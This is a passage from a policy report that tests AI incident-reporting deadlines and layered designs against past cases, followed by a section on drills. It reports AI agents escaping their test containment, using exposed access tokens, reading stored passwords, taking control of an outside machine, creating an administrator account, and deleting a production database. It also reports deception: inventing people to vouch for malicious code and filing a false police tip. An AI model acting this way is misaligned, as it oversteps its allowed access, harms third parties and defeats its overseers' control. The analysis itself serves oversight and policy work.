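| About 26 May: a team sees agents' messages and forbidden internet access | 27 May | 29 May | 10 June |
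| 27 June: an alert, which responders trace to a hacking test | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July, 19:50: responders open a security incident | 6 July, 19:50 | 8 July, 19:50 | 20 July, 19:50 |
| 19 July, 12:03: another alert | 20 July, 12:03 | 22 July, 12:03 | 3 August, 12:03 |
| 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 21 July | 23 July | 4 August |

The first recorded action against Hugging Face came at 02:28 on 9 July, and seven of the 15 dates fall before it. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours brings the notice forward by 14 days, but counting from the event in the first row instead of the last brings it forward by 55 days. A 15-day deadline counted from May would have produced a notice four weeks before the attack, while a 24-hour deadline counted from 20 July would have produced one eight days after the attack ended.

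The length of the deadline matters most for the incident that responders opened on 5 July. A 72-hour notice would have been due six hours and 38 minutes before the attack began, but by then OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests, and agents had been back on the internet since just after midnight. A 24-hour notice would have been due the evening before the tests resumed, when someone outside the company could still have asked OpenAI to delay them. A 72-hour deadline counted from the 19 July alert would have fallen on 22 July, the day after OpenAI told the public.

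This doesn't show that a 24-hour rule would have prevented the break-in. On 5 July, responders found that OpenAI's software store had been taken over. None of the AI laws then in force clearly covered the takeover, but a reporting threshold based on a list of control breaches would have covered it.

An honest notice would also have left out the agents' message board because, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, the leaders of the response did not know about it. The staff who handled the 27 June alert did know about it, according to OpenAI's technical report. The notice would therefore have described a compromised software store that the company had already taken offline and rebuilt, and a busy official might reasonably have filed it without following up.

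Even an alert official could not have warned Hugging Face, because nothing the responders knew pointed to it as a target. The official could only have pressed OpenAI to keep the tests switched off. If the authority had taken 24 hours to reply, which is the target in the EU's NIS2 directive, its reply to a 72-hour notice would have arrived 17 hours after the attack began, but still about 33 hours before the first internal data got out. OpenAI did alert one outsider in time. On 6 July it told JFrog, the company that makes the software store, about the weakness its agents had exploited, but the agents then got out through a different one.

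A notice in May might have given Hugging Face more information it could act on. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated test found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally exposed online, and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's own site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and it isn't clear that the team that noticed the forbidden internet access also saw the agents use the tokens. But if Hugging Face had been told, it could have started looking for exposed tokens more than six weeks before agents collected 14 of them from a public dataset on 10 July.

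Testing a rule against a famous incident also measures only the rule's benefit. To estimate its burden, a drafter should test it on ordinary cases too, such as 100 security incidents picked at random from a company's records. If five of them would have required a notice and the company records 2,000 incidents a year, it would send about 100 notices a year.

Keeping some incidents back until the rule is written helps, because a rule drafted with one case in mind will do well on that case. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what the agents had done, so the same caution applies.

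### Cases in which the deadline matters little

Anthropic found its model's false police tip after 72 days, on 28 September, and reported it on 7 October, day 81.

| Deadline, counted from discovery | Notice due | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 29 September | 73 |
| 72 hours | 1 October | 75 |
| 15 days | 13 October | 87 |

The strictest of these deadlines would have cut the delay by a tenth, and Anthropic would have met the loosest six days early. A duty to search the logs would have shortened the delay far more. Under the 14-day search rule suggested earlier, Anthropic would have counted as aware of the tip by 1 August, so even with a 15-day deadline the notice would have been due on 16 August. That is 44 days earlier than it would have been due under a 24-hour deadline counted from the actual discovery.

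The replay also exposes a problem with the threshold, because Anthropic could argue that Claude had broken no limit. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A drafter who wants such cases reported should add false statements to public bodies to the limits that apply whatever the operator's instructions.

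The longer an incident stays hidden, the less the reporting deadline matters. SecurityWeek attributes the January break-in to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The delay in that case was at least six months, and a 24-hour deadline would have shortened it by two weeks compared with a 15-day deadline.

Knight Capital's trading software caused its damage between 9:30, when the market opened, and 10:15. Even a one-hour reporting deadline counted from the opening would have expired at 10:30, 15 minutes after the damage ended. Counted from the first of the emails that staff ignored, sent at 8:01, the deadline would have expired 29 minutes before the market opened. But anyone who had read and understood that email could have kept the software switched off more quickly than they could have written a report.

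OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a more recent and even faster failure. PocketOS runs software for rental businesses, and the agent misinterpreted a routine task there. No notice could have stopped the deletion, but the outage lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS's customers needed to know about it from the start. A 24-hour notice would have been due six hours before the outage ended, and a 72-hour notice 42 hours after. A replay should therefore record when the effects end as well as when the agent stops.

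*Incident 1471* in the AI Incident Database falls between these cases. An internal AI agent at Meta reportedly gave an employee bad advice, which exposed sensitive data to unauthorised colleagues for nearly two hours. All three deadlines would have come too late to limit the exposure, but a notice could still have helped the people whose data was involved.

### A layered design and two single deadlines

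Suppose a drafter is considering a rule with five layers:

- Software automatically blocks an agent that breaks a listed limit.
- The company warns affected parties as soon as it has reasonable grounds to believe that its agent has affected them.
- It sends the authority a first notice within 24 hours of awareness.
- It sends an update whenever a material fact changes.
- It files a final report 30 days after the first notice.

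The alternatives are a single report within 72 hours of awareness and a single report within 15 days. To keep the comparison fair, all three designs use the same reporting threshold, and every case below meets it.

The table includes an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took harmful actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, during a hacking test. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it.

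| Incident | Layered design | Single 72-hour report | Single 15-day report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, aware on 5 July | Notice by 6 July, before the tests resume | 8 July, after agents are back online | 20 July, a week after the attack ends |
| AISI, aware on 28 July | Prompt warnings to the people its agents had targeted; notice by 29 July | 31 July | 12 August, eight days after AISI's public account |
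| False police tip, found on 28 September | Prompt warning to the police; notice by 29 September | 1 October | 13 October, four days after Anthropic's public account |
| PocketOS, aware at the deletion | A block might prevent it; otherwise, customers hear during the outage | 42 hours after the outage ends | Almost two weeks after the outage ends |

Automatic containment can help most in fast incidents. The alert at OpenAI on 19 July is an example. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff who receive a severe alert about an agent's behaviour are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the tests would have stopped at about 12:33. Responders began to stop them at 17:37. In the five hours between, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took full control of a machine outside their container and created an administrator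 account.

The automatic block is also the layer a drafter can rely on least. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to contain the agents automatically, but they got out in May and again in July. The notices and warnings exist partly for cases where the block fails.

AISI's response came close to the layered design. It ended all the test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It then worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) dates the public disclosure to 4 August. AISI has not said when it told GitHub, so some of the people its agents targeted may have waited up to a week. Some of them had received harmful files, which stayed dangerous after the agents had stopped. A prompt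 warning would have helped these people most, but neither single deadline requires one.

For the authority, though, the 72-hour report might have been better in this case. AISI needed "hours and days" to go through 122 test runs and establish that agents had misbehaved in ten of them, so a notice after 24 hours might have mentioned only the first of the ten. Because AISI had stopped the agents, waiting two more days would have given the authority a fuller account at little risk.

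The 15-day report would have been the most accurate. If OpenAI had reported 72 hours after linking its agents to the break-in, it could have wrongly said on 23 July that every copy of the main model family was off, and a rule requiring only one report would not have made it correct the error. By the 15-day deadline, 4 August, OpenAI had found the remaining version and learned that agents had used accounts on four other services. The 15-day deadline would also have worked reasonably well for the false tip, provided that Anthropic told the police separately, because a single report could have covered the whole investigation.

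The layered design would have captured the same corrections through updates, but OpenAI would have had to write at least five reports instead of one. That seems worthwhile for an incident that is spreading or could soon recur. It is probably too much for a small incident that the company has already contained, but the longer deadlines proposed earlier for contained incidents would reduce the burden.

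The replay also suggests that 30 days is too short for a final report on a complicated incident. If the first notice had been filed on 21 July, the final report would have been due on 20 August, six days before OpenAI published its technical report. A 60-day limit would have moved the deadline to 19 September.

### Drills

A replay can't show whether people would follow the rule at three o'clock on a Sunday morning. A drill can, at least in part.

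The US government held its first exercise with industry on AI security incidents in June 2024. CISA brought more than 50 AI experts to a Microsoft building in Virginia, where they spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. One aim was to assess how well government, companies and international partners could share information, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice from the body that shares security information with US water utilities. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* covers this exercise and a second one.

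About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. They helped shape a playbook that, according to CISA, guides companies on sharing information voluntarily and explains what the agency may do with it. It makes sense to prioritise explaining what the recipient will do, given that Australian officials took 12 days to ask OpenAI their first question. But CISA does not appear to have published how long participants took to recognise the incident, stop it or tell anyone, and anyone drafting a deadline needs those figures.

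CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024), on a national cybersecurity exercise centred on food and agriculture, found that organisations still had trouble linking their technical response to their business response. This weakness also matters for AI. OpenAI had a similar problem when it failed to pass on what some staff knew about the message board. There is no standard drill for this yet. NIST lists an update of its general guide to incident response as future work, along with possible new resources to help model developers prepare.

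A drafter could build a drill from OpenAI's timeline with the names removed. One engineer gets the observation from May, another the alert from June and a third the compromised software store from July. The organisers then see whether the three combine their evidence before a manager approves the restart. A second company could play Hugging Face and hold the rest of the evidence, while officials receive both companies' notices and try to match them.

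The organisers should record:

- the time from the first clue until somebody understands it
- the time taken to stop every copy of the agent, and how many copies the team missed
- how long the people stopping the agent spent on the report
- the time until somebody at the affected party could act on the warning
- the share of answers marked "known" that were true
- the time until the authority did something useful

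Most tabletop exercises start with someone announcing that an incident has happened, so they can't measure detection lag. A company can measure it by planting harmless fake incidents in its logs without telling the people who review the logs. If it plants 20 and the reviewers find 12 within 14 days, the 14-day detection rate is 60%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, so the company should repeat the test before relying on the result.

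Drills could also help settle whether reporting slows containment. Organisers would randomly assign half the teams to send a first notice during the drill and compare how long each half takes to stop the agent. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of teams needed in each half is roughly

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If containment times typically vary by 60 minutes and the organisers want to detect a 30-minute delay, they need about 63 teams in each half. No single company will run that many drills in a year, but an authority could pool the results of short drills at many companies if the companies all measured containment the same way.
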